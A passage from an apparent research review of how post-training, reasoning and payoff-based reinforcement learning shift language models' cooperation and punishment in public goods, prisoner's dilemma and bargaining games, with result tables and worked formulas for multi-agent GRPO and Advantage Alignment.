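| Zephyr 7B | 48% | 54% | 89% | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 39% | 46% | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 16% | 53% | 41% | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10% | 7% | 13% | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |

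The base models' average is high because those in the first three lineages contribute almost every time. They may do so only because they are biased toward one label.

The traveler's dilemma helps distinguish such a bias from generosity. If the two claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus a penalty for the other. Cooperative players therefore make high claims. The SmolLM2 base model chose the cooperative option at least 99 per cent of the time in five of the two-option games, yet its claims in the traveler's dilemma averaged only 4 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest. In *The Memory Curse*, whose framework the newer study partly reuses, contributing is labelled A0 and the highest claim is labelled A3. If the newer study kept that order, a preference for the first label would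 explain both results.

Across the seven lineages, claims averaged about 40 per cent of the range in base models, 67 per cent after SFT and 62 per cent at the Aligned stage. Post-training therefore seems to have made models more cooperative in this game.

The average fall in public goods contributions depends on three lineages whose base models nearly always contribute, whatever the payoffs. In the other four, average contributions rise from 28 per cent for base models to 38 per cent after SFT and 47 per cent at the Aligned stage. This rise doesn't prove that post-training makes models generous, because excluding the highest base rates makes a rise more likely. The fall in the resource game is more robust, since it also appears in these four lineages, which take the smaller amount 45 per cent of the time before post-training and 27 per cent after SFT.

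The history effects have a similar weakness. If a base model contributes in every round, its history contains only contributions, so a longer history adds nothing new. The Zephyr base model, which contributes about half the time at every return, also shows almost no history effect. With more history, the remaining three base models lost 4.0 points on average and their SFT successors lost 8.9. The loss grew from base to SFT in two of these lineages but shrank in InternLM2.

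A more cautious reading is that post-training makes models respond more to what the prompt contains, including payoffs and past rounds. Results from Liu and colleagues support this. They gave models scripted histories and told them either that the round was the last or that the game would continue. In the resource game, saying the game would continue increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 at the Aligned stage. In the public goods game, it changed average contributions by less than 4 points at every stage, so greater responsiveness does not always change how much models cooperate.

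A model's choices can also change with the payoffs without following the incentives. In the resource game, the Aligned DeepSeekMath model showed restraint about 9 per cent of the time when the temptation to take more was lowest or highest, but about 35 per cent of the time at the two levels in between. Those two levels were not in the study's original set of payoffs, so a difference between batches of runs may be responsible.

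### One decision or two hundred rounds

In one-shot public goods games, the Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT checkpoints, but in repeated play with forty visible rounds they contributed 0.8 percentage points less often. Developers often test models on single decisions, and such a test would have given a misleading picture of the Aligned checkpoints.

The second figure averages results from very different lineages. DPO raised Zephyr's contributions by about 35 points, while mathematical training lowered DeepSeekMath's by about 32. The average difference in repeated play would be a gain of 4.4 points without DeepSeekMath and a loss of 6.7 without Zephyr. The one-shot advantage is more consistent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 15 points. The interval for the change between the two formats is a loss of 28 points to a gain of 9, so the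 public goods results alone do not show that repetition removes the advantage.

The evidence from the volunteer's dilemma is clearer. Aligned models volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than SFT models in single decisions and 7.3 percentage points less often in repeated play. The difference fell from single to repeated play in all seven lineages. But only the repeated prompts told models to maximise long-run points, so the change could come from that instruction, from repetition, or from both.

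Past rounds can affect contributions even in the last round. In another test, models saw either real records from earlier games or the same prompt with the records removed. When the prompt said the round was the last, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after SFT and 12 points at the Aligned stage. The effect varied widely between lineages, and removing the records also shortened the prompt, which could account for some of the difference.

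### Further training in one lineage

Three checkpoints give only a rough picture of post-training, so Liu and colleagues studied seven checkpoints of Nemotron-Cascade, which NVIDIA built on Qwen3 8B. The table shows cooperation across the six two-option games.

| Checkpoint | One-shot | Two visible rounds | Forty visible rounds | History effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
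| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Software engineering | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

When forty rounds were visible, cooperation fell by 16 points over the first two steps of post-training. It then recovered in a single step of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. Nothing in the description of that step concerns cooperation, so the recovery was probably a side effect.

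The recovery came with a temporary loss of sensitivity to payoffs. In five of the games, RLHF models cooperated 12.6 points less at the least favourable payoffs than at the most favourable, according to a fitted line. After instruction-following training, the difference was 0.75 points, so the model barely responded to incentives, as some base models also seem to do. After the training on code, the difference returned to 12.6 points, while cooperation stayed high. The final model cooperated about as often as the base model and responded more than twice as strongly to payoffs.

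This is only one lineage, and its history effects depend partly on which games are counted. All six post-trained checkpoints lost more cooperation than the base model when the trust game is included, but the code checkpoint lost slightly less than the base model when it is left out. Still, the lineage shows that a fall in cooperation at one stage need not last, so an evaluation of an earlier checkpoint may be a poor guide to the model that a developer releases.

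All the lineages are also small by current standards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Teo's tests, only the largest model, with 32 billion, distinguished games with a known end from games without one, so a larger model might react quite differently to the instructions about future rounds.

### Why Teo's instruction-tuned models give more

Teo found what looks like the opposite result in Qwen 2.5. Instruction-tuned models contributed more than base models in the first round, and this difference was larger than the effect of model size, temperature, numerical precision or prompt framing. Teo's regression gives a coefficient of −0.120 for one standard deviation of the base-or-instruct setting. Switching from instruct to base is a change of two standard deviations, so it lowers contributions by 0.24. If contributions are measured as shares of the 20-token endowment, as the small standard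 errors suggest, the gap is 4.8 tokens in the first round and 3.2 tokens in rounds 6 to 10.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

| | Teo | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's task | Complete a sentence with a number | Write a reason, then choose a label |
| Possible contributions | 0 to 20 tokens | All or nothing |
| Stated aim | None, except in the competitive prompt | Maximise long-run points |
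| Horizon | Ten announced rounds | A 99 per cent chance of another round |
| Main measure | First round, and average of rounds 6 to 10 | Average of 200 rounds |

The way base models answer probably explains much of the conflict. If a base model tends to complete the sentence with a middling number, it would give about half the endowment in Teo's game. If it also tends to choose one label, its contribution rate in the other game would be near 0 or 100 per cent. Neither figure would be good evidence of its willingness to contribute. An instruction-tuned model could still give more than the base model in Teo's game, but it may not have room to do so in the other, where the base model could already be near 100 per cent.

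In the other study, the only lineage that starts from a Qwen model matches Teo's results. Nemotron-Cascade's contributions rose from 16 per cent in the base model to 53 per cent after SFT, and were still 41 per cent after RLHF. This suggests that the two studies disagree partly because they included different base models, though it is not a replication, since these are Qwen3 models and Teo's are Qwen 2.5.

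The number of rounds may explain more of the difference. Teo's instruction-tuned models lost about a third of their lead over base models between the first round and the second half of the game, because the base models' contributions rose faster. Ten rounds may be too few for the lead to disappear, whereas the opening rounds have very little effect on an average over 200.

The stated aim could also lower contributions more in instruction-tuned models, because they are trained to follow such statements. Teo's competitive prompt, which includes such an aim, made larger models contribute less and smaller models contribute more. This result covers base and instruct models together, but it shows that the effect of an aim depends on the model.

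Both sets of results are consistent with a model that starts generously after post-training and then reacts more strongly to what happens. A direct test would run every checkpoint with the labels in both orders, with and without the aim, and report the first round separately. Until someone runs that test, it isn't safe to claim that post-training generally makes models cooperative, or that it generally makes them uncooperative.

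### Do post-trained models predict people less well?

Post-training could make a model more or less like people whether it raises or lowers contributions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. They gave each model the transcript up to a participant's choice and recorded the probability the model assigned to that choice.

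The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A model that gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gives it 0.5 scores 0.69. The scores come from held-out participants, at most 100 from each dataset.

Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they recurred across families and sizes. Post-trained models also picked people's most likely choice less often, so too little variation in their answers doesn't fully explain their worse predictions.

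The gap between assistants and their own base models has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did, because the base models improved over the same period.

The collection includes repeated two-player games and Alsobay and others' large public goods experiments with punishment. Binz and colleagues found some loss in every domain, including economic games, with the largest losses in reasoning and language tasks. They group results by domain, so they do not separate contributing from punishing.

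In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how well each predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated matrix games (a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game). After they excluded pairs that gave unusable or uninformative predictions, the base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the matrix games, it did better in 81 of 94.

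Base models still led by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same plain text or the same chat format, so prompt format cannot explain the result. The advantage was larger in bigger models, so it is less likely to be only a small-model effect. The counts overstate the independent evidence, since many pairs come from the same model family, and the prisoner's dilemma data also appear in Psych-201.

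In one-shot games the result reversed, with post-trained models ahead in 57 of 71 pairs. Post-trained models also led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on. In the first rounds of persuasion and negotiation, post-trained models were narrowly ahead.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which is a good guide to simple decisions but a poor one once people start reacting to each other. They connect this to the mathematics of preference training. Standard RLHF rewards approved answers but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The best policy under this objective is

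new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model predicts that a player who has just suffered a defection will defect in return 60 per cent of the time and cooperate 40 per cent of the time. If the answer "cooperate" earns one more unit of reward and β is 0.5, its weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The predicted chance of cooperation then rises from 40 to 83 per cent. With β at 0.2, it rises to 99 per cent. A modest preference among judges can thus nearly eliminate a common human response from the model's predictions.

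This mechanism does not explain the results in self-play. If judges favoured cooperative answers, preference training should make models cooperate more in long games, and on average it did not. Most of the added history effect had also already appeared after SFT, which this mechanism does not cover. Predicting people also differs from playing, because a model could correctly expect a person to stop contributing and still contribute itself.

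Further training does not have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier and smaller version of their collection. On tasks outside its training, it predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The loss in ordinary assistants therefore seems to come from what developers train them on. This result does not show whether Centaur would also contribute and punish like a person in live play.

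### Paid punishment

None of these comparisons measures how post-training changes paid punishment. The games that Liu and colleagues used have no punishment stage, and Teo reports punishment only for instruction-tuned models. Psych-201 contains human punishment decisions, but a model's ability to predict them would not show whom the model itself would punish.

Finished models punish readily in some settings. According to *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 paid to punish unfair divisions of money more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and cost generally affected them less than it affected people. The models seem to be applying a fairness rule, which post-training could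 plausibly teach. But the rule could equally have come from the original training text, and telling which would require results from the base models and intermediate checkpoints.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, and each could play the same scripted rounds and then decide how many points to assign to a free rider, an equal contributor and a higher contributor. Because base models have trouble with instructions, researchers could measure the probability each checkpoint gives to every possible number, as Shapira and colleagues do for "accept" and "reject". They found that this works only when the prompt ends in a structured form for the model to complete. With looser endings, the probability base models gave to valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10.

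## What reasoning training changes

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes what a model is rewarded for and teaches it to write out long reasoning before it answers. Either change could affect how the model plays. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models with and without reasoning in one-shot games, which show how a model treats others before they have done anything to it.

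### Asking one model to reason

Their public goods game has four players with 100 points each. Each player either contributes all 100 points or keeps them, and the pool is doubled and split equally. Each contributed point therefore returns 0.5 points to every player, so contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off whatever the others do. The prompt doesn't name the game or state an aim. It describes future interaction as uncertain, so the model can't be sure that the round is the last.

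GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then told it to write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing (chain of thought). Five or six steps cut its contribution rate by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps the rate was 33 per cent. Introducing reasoning therefore caused most of the fall, and further steps added little. In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out and compared the consequences of each option, and ended with "maximizing self-interest", although nobody had given it that aim.

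In another test, GPT-4o was shown its first answer and could revise it, which lowered contributions to about 40 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because a request to reconsider may imply that the first answer was wrong. That answer was nearly always to contribute, so almost any revision meant keeping the points. Even choosing at random the second time would have lowered contributions to 50 per cent. The 15-step result is too low for random choice to explain.

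### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared five reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner. In their prisoner's dilemma, it can give up 100 points so that its partner receives 200. In the prompt for second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from someone else.

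The table shows the average percentage given in the dictator game and the percentage of 100 trials in which the model cooperated or punished. The figure without reasoning comes first.

| Pair | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
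| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Reasoning models cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, though DeepSeek's drop from 3 to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance. The size of the drop varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 per cent of public goods trials with thinking on, while DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 per cent without reasoning.

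Giving less sometimes made a model more like people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, cite a human average of about 28 per cent in the dictator game. The reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude all gave within five percentage points of that average, while their non-reasoning counterparts gave 41 to 49 per cent.

The evidence that reasoning models punish less is weaker. Second-party punishment fell in every pair, but third-party punishment rose slightly in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. In the sixth game, the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner. Refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a model with a higher minimum is more willing to give up points to punish unfairness. DeepSeek's minimum rose from 10 to 22 points with reasoning, and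 Claude's from 20 to 22.

Most of the reasoning models also punished far more often than they cooperated. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good, yet in all 100 trials it spent 6 points to punish a stranger for taking from another stranger. R1 would have little reason to spend those points if it favored individual economic rationality, as Li and Shirado say reasoning models do.

The order of the options may have inflated the drops in both cooperation and punishment. In all four games with labeled options, Option A was the one that cooperated or punished, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomize the order. If a model favored the first option and reasoning removed that bias, both cooperation and punishment would appear to fall. The dictator and ultimatum games avoid this problem because the model writes a number. Dictator gifts fell significantly in all five pairs,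 so the claim about cooperation still holds. The minimum acceptable offer fell clearly only for Qwen, so the evidence for a drop in punishment comes mostly from games where this bias is possible.

These games also can't measure antisocial punishment, since the only players a model could punish had kept or taken points at another's expense.

### What each comparison isolates

"Reasoning" can mean written steps requested in the prompt, a thinking mode that runs when the model answers, or the reinforcement learning used to train the model to reason. The comparisons so far vary different combinations of these.

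| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps | The prompt and the written reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, thinking on and off | Reasoning at answer time |
| GPT-4o and o1; Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking; DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Training and reasoning at answer time |

None of these pairs of models isolates reasoning training. Turning off thinking in Claude and Qwen doesn't remove the effects of their training. The other three pairs may differ in more than reasoning, although Li and Shirado assume that models released close together have similar base data.

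The best evidence on the effects of the training itself comes from the model lineages Liu and colleagues studied, in which every checkpoint wrote a reason before choosing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics almost eliminated DeepSeekMath's contributions in public goods games but barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation. Both results come from repeated games where the stated aim was to maximize points, so they may not apply to one-shot games.

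*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) attributes Qwen2.5-7B's free riding to high reasoning ability. The free riding held back groups in a game where Llama3-8B succeeded. But neither is a reasoning model, and they come from different developers, so many other differences could explain the result.

Thinking modes made little difference in Affonso's ten-round games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for V3. The extra cooperation came after the other player had defected, when R1 cooperated 22.8 per cent of the time and V3 8.8 per cent.

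This seems to conflict with the one-shot results, but the experiments differ. Cooperation can raise a player's own score in a repeated game, so a model that reasons has less cause to abandon it. Affonso also randomized the labels and their order, which removes the possible bias toward Option A. And the models without a thinking mode still wrote visible reasons for their choices, so the study compared more reasoning with less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found lower contributions from reasoning models in repeated play, but they compared different models rather than the same model with thinking on and off.

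### Tests of newer models

More recent models often defect in one-shot games even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time, and Gemini did so with thinking on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it kept its points in about 80 per cent of public goods decisions.

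Tewolde and colleagues have only narrow evidence for their conclusion that non-reasoning models now fail to cooperate too. Every prompt told the model to maximize its own points, which favors defection. Only Gemini 3 Flash with thinking off answered directly. The other models had to reason step by step, even Qwen3-30B, which the study counts as a non-reasoning model. Running the same games without the instruction to maximize points would show whether Gemini 3 Flash defects by default.

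GPT-4o's remaining cooperation was not all generosity either. In some cases it recognized which action paid more, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Reasoning models can cooperate a great deal in repeated games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with one designed to exploit them. Average cooperation was 57 per cent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the earlier Claude 3.5, and it rose from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 54 per cent for GPT-5.2.

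The three newer models differed most in the last round against a generous partner, although all three can reason about what the last round means. Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation; otherwise, its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expressions.

de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and the newer ones always did. The newer models still did better than the older ones with less thinking allowed, so answer-time reasoning probably isn't the whole cause. The two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training, and only the newer models had to explain every decision in the main runs.

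### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

One explanation is that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to look for a single correct answer, and in a one-shot game the obvious candidate is the option that earns the most. DeepSeekMath's decline fits this account. But prompting alone lowered GPT-4o's contributions to 33 per cent, so the effect doesn't require this kind of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 93 per cent shows that a model can reason at length and still contribute. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that ordinary models now defect because developers train them on written reasoning too. A simpler explanation for their results is that they instructed the models to maximize points.

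Li and Shirado suggest that competition in training may also matter, since many reasoning benchmarks resemble exams or board games where success means beating others. The reasons models give for their choices don't support this. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify those reasons, competitiveness almost never appeared, whereas the player's own earnings appeared in about 90 per cent of the public goods cases. A player can try to earn more points without trying to beat the others. But written reasons may not reveal what drives a choice.

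Models may instead recall the textbook answer, which for a single round is to defect. In repeated games, recall could lead them to cooperate, because they may have read that cooperation is the best strategy. This is partly why Li and Shirado did not tell models that their game was repeated. The newer models always cooperated in the harmony game, which counts against simple recall of "defect" and suggests that they work out the answer from the payoffs, at least in two-player games. Recall also does not easily explain why o1 contributed in 20 per cent of trials, and somewhat more often when it started with more points.

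Some prompts ask the model to act in its own interest, which could explain much of the defection in *CoopEval*. Li and Shirado's prompts stated no such aim, but reasoning may have led GPT-4o to adopt that aim anyway, as in the five-step example. Mentioning points and earnings in a prompt could encourage this.

The best explanation of these results is that reasoning makes the payoffs clear, and other training influences what the model does with them. A model that works through the public goods game finds that keeping the points earns it 50 more, and it will keep them if it is inclined to maximize its earnings. In a harmony game, or with a partner who reciprocates, the same calculation favors cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably gave more weight to something other than its own points. A direct test would compare one model with its thinking on and off, vary the stated aim and the payoffs,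 and shuffle the order of the options.

### Are people generous until they think?

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Rand and his colleagues found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took longer, and that making people decide quickly increased contributions. Their explanation, which became known as the social heuristics hypothesis, is that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life because they meet again, so it becomes a habit. They carry the habit into anonymous games, where it doesn't benefit them, unless they have time to notice the difference. On a rival view, people are selfish by default and need self-control to be generous.

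Later experiments have given mixed results. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) found no effect of time pressure in the same kind of game, with four players and a return of 0.5. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014) found that time pressure increased cooperation, even when the instructions presented the game as a competition that players could win only by not contributing.

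Much of the dispute concerns people who miss the time limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports that many participants in the key studies missed it, and that the effect appeared only when researchers excluded them. Excluding them can create a false effect, because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't, but including them can hide a real one, because some of the "fast" group had plenty of time to think. The paper uses tests designed to reduce this problem, and the results support the hypothesis.

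Even where the effect appears, it may be temporary or limited to some people. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022), time pressure raised cooperation in the first rounds, but the effect did not last. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues studied how 652 people divided money within a group. Slower choices were slightly less generous among people who tended to see things from others' point of view. People who did so less showed the opposite trend, though it could be chance. Response times are also hard to interpret, because people take longer over choices they find difficult.

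The human evidence is therefore too unsettled to explain what models do. The comparison is also loose, because time pressure stops people from thinking for long, whereas a model that answers directly gives whatever response its training has made most likely. DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points when it answered directly, so not every model starts with a generous response that reasoning could suppress.

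Evidence from inside a model also complicates the parallel. Zhang and colleagues identified internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that differed when a prompt told it to be generous or selfish in the dictator game. They sorted some of these features by whether they were more active in quick, associative tasks or in multi-step reasoning. Fairness features were mostly in the reasoning group, while self-interest features were in both. Under the generous prompt, setting the reasoning features to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the associative features. In this model, generosity depends more on the features linked to deliberation than on those linked to quick association. But Llama-3.1-8B is not a reasoning model, and features that are active in multi-step problems are only a rough counterpart to deliberation in people.

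## Training models on the payoffs of the game itself

Researchers can also train a model on the game itself, which none of the training covered so far does. The model plays many times, and its reward is based on the payoffs. Piche and colleagues compared three such rewards: each player's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs, and the player's own payoff plus a term that accounts for how the other player learns. The resulting models played very differently from one another.

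### The games

Each of the three games has two players and lasts ten rounds, and neither player can pay to punish the other. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The prompt labels the options A and B and doesn't name the game.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both can see all the values. In Trust-and-Split, they divide only ten coins, and each player receives a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

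The two players earn the most together when the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player earns 100 and the other earns 0, so if the winning hand alternates, each averages 50 a round. But a player gets more coins by asking for all ten, whatever the partner asks for. If both do this, each gets five coins, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

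### Rewarding each player's own payoff

For this reward, Piche and colleagues extended GRPO, the method used in Olmo 3's reasoning training, to two players. They call the result multi-agent GRPO. Both players are copies of the model in its current state, and training repeats four steps:

1. Start several games from the same random seed, so that the hands or item values are identical, and play each one to the end.
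2. For each turn, add up the payoffs the player received from then on, giving later rounds less weight. This is the return, G.
3. Subtract the average return in the other games of the group. The difference is the advantage, A.
4. Make the text the player wrote in that turn more likely if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

With K games in a group, the advantage in game k is

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = G⁽ᵏ⁾ − (sum of the other games' returns) / (K − 1)

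For example, if a player's returns from four games are 30, 20, 25 and 25, the advantage in the first game is its return minus the mean of the other three, 30 − 70/3, or about 6.7. Training would make the player's actions in that game more likely.

This calculation includes the partner's reactions within a game. If the partner already retaliates, defecting lowers the player's later payoffs and therefore its return. The calculation leaves out the partner's learning. A greedy move changes the partner's payoffs, which changes how the partner will play after its own next update. But the player's update treats the partner's strategy as fixed, even when the partner is a copy about to receive the same training.

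The omission helps explain why the models become greedier. A model that often cooperates but rarely retaliates gives its partner little reason to cooperate. Games in which a copy plays more greedily therefore score above the group average, and training makes both copies greedier. Once both are greedy, a copy that cooperates alone scores below average, so training discourages cooperation.

All the models that Piche and colleagues trained this way, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the greedy payoff and then declined. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would before their payoffs collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models honestly told each other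 their hands but still asked for all the coins.

Backward induction from a known last round is probably not the main cause, because Piche and colleagues report no difference when they trained on games of random length.

Training on one's own payoff does not always produce greed either. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it faced. These learners came to cooperate with one another. Learners that played only other learners, or that were told which kind of partner they had, ended in mutual defection.

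Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. Training with varied partners teaches a learner to adapt within a game. This makes it open to extortion, in which a partner cooperates just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward more cooperation. They tested each step separately, over ten runs with different random seeds, and found the predicted behavior each time. If the same holds for language models, the greedy behavior that Piche and colleagues found may come partly from training models only against copies of themselves.

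### Rewarding the sum of payoffs

Giving both players the sum of their payoffs removes the conflict between them. In Trust-and-Split, models trained on this reward earned 49.9 each when they played one another, almost the maximum of 50.

The models trained with a shared goal earned 17.5 against models trained on their own payoffs, which earned 50.6. A player that gave up the coins only when it held the losing hand would still get five of them with the winning hand, and so average 25. Since the shared-goal models earned less than that, they must sometimes have asked for too little even when the coins were worth more to them. They had no practice in refusing, because their partners in training always had the same goal.

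The greedy player earned 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 a cooperative partner would have earned, while the other player lost 32.4. A model trained on summed payoffs can therefore lose heavily even when its partner has little to gain from greed.

In a public goods game, this reward would favor contributing no matter what the others do. Under the rules of the sixteen-city experiment, each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so keeping a token always results in a lower reward than contributing it. Training would probably produce a player that contributes everything even when the rest of the group free rides, a type that Thöni and Volk found to be very rare among people.

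### Accounting for how the other player learns

Opponent shaping methods influence how a partner learns. An early one, LOLA, calculates how the partner's next update will respond to the player's actions. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on models with billions of parameters.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, describe a method that needs less computation. They assume that the partner is learning to increase its own return and is more likely to choose actions that it expects to bring a high return. The player should therefore help the partner if the partner's earlier actions turned out well for the player, so that the partner learns to repeat them, and harm the partner if those actions turned out badly.

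Advantage Alignment builds this into the update. In place of the player's own advantage in round t, training uses

C = A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × S, where S = γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …

- A¹ₜ is the player's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary training.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in this round, which is positive if the round is turning out better than average for the partner.
- S adds up the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if the game has been going well for the player.
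- γ, a number below 1, makes distant rounds count less.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At zero, only ordinary training remains.

Take an invented case in round 3, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The player's advantages were +2 in round 1 and +1 in round 2, so S = 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. Suppose that helping now costs the player 1 and gains the partner 3, measured as advantages. The player's credit for helping is

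−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.52 = −1 + 3.40 = +2.40

Ordinary training would have given helping a credit of −1, making it less likely. If the first two rounds had gone equally badly, S would be −2.52 and the credit for helping would be −4.40. The table also lists the credit for harming the partner, which raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3.

| Earlier rounds | Credit for helping | Credit for harming |
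|---|---|---|
| Went well for the player (S = +2.52) | +2.40 | −2.40 |
| Went badly for the player (S = −2.52) | −4.40 | +4.40 |
| Ordinary training (β = 0) | −1 | +1 |

The added term thus rewards helping after good treatment and harming after bad treatment. But because S measures only how well the player has done, a player that did well by exploiting its partner also has a positive S and would be rewarded for helping next.

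The strength of the added term, β, needs careful tuning. The term multiplies two advantages, so doubling every payoff quadruples it but only doubles the ordinary part of the credit. Piche and colleagues divide the payoffs by a constant and choose β separately for each game, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β is too large, a model can raise the added term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

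Training requires the partner's payoffs, which are easy to get when the developer controls both players. The finished model doesn't need them and receives only the information any other player would.

### What the reciprocating models do

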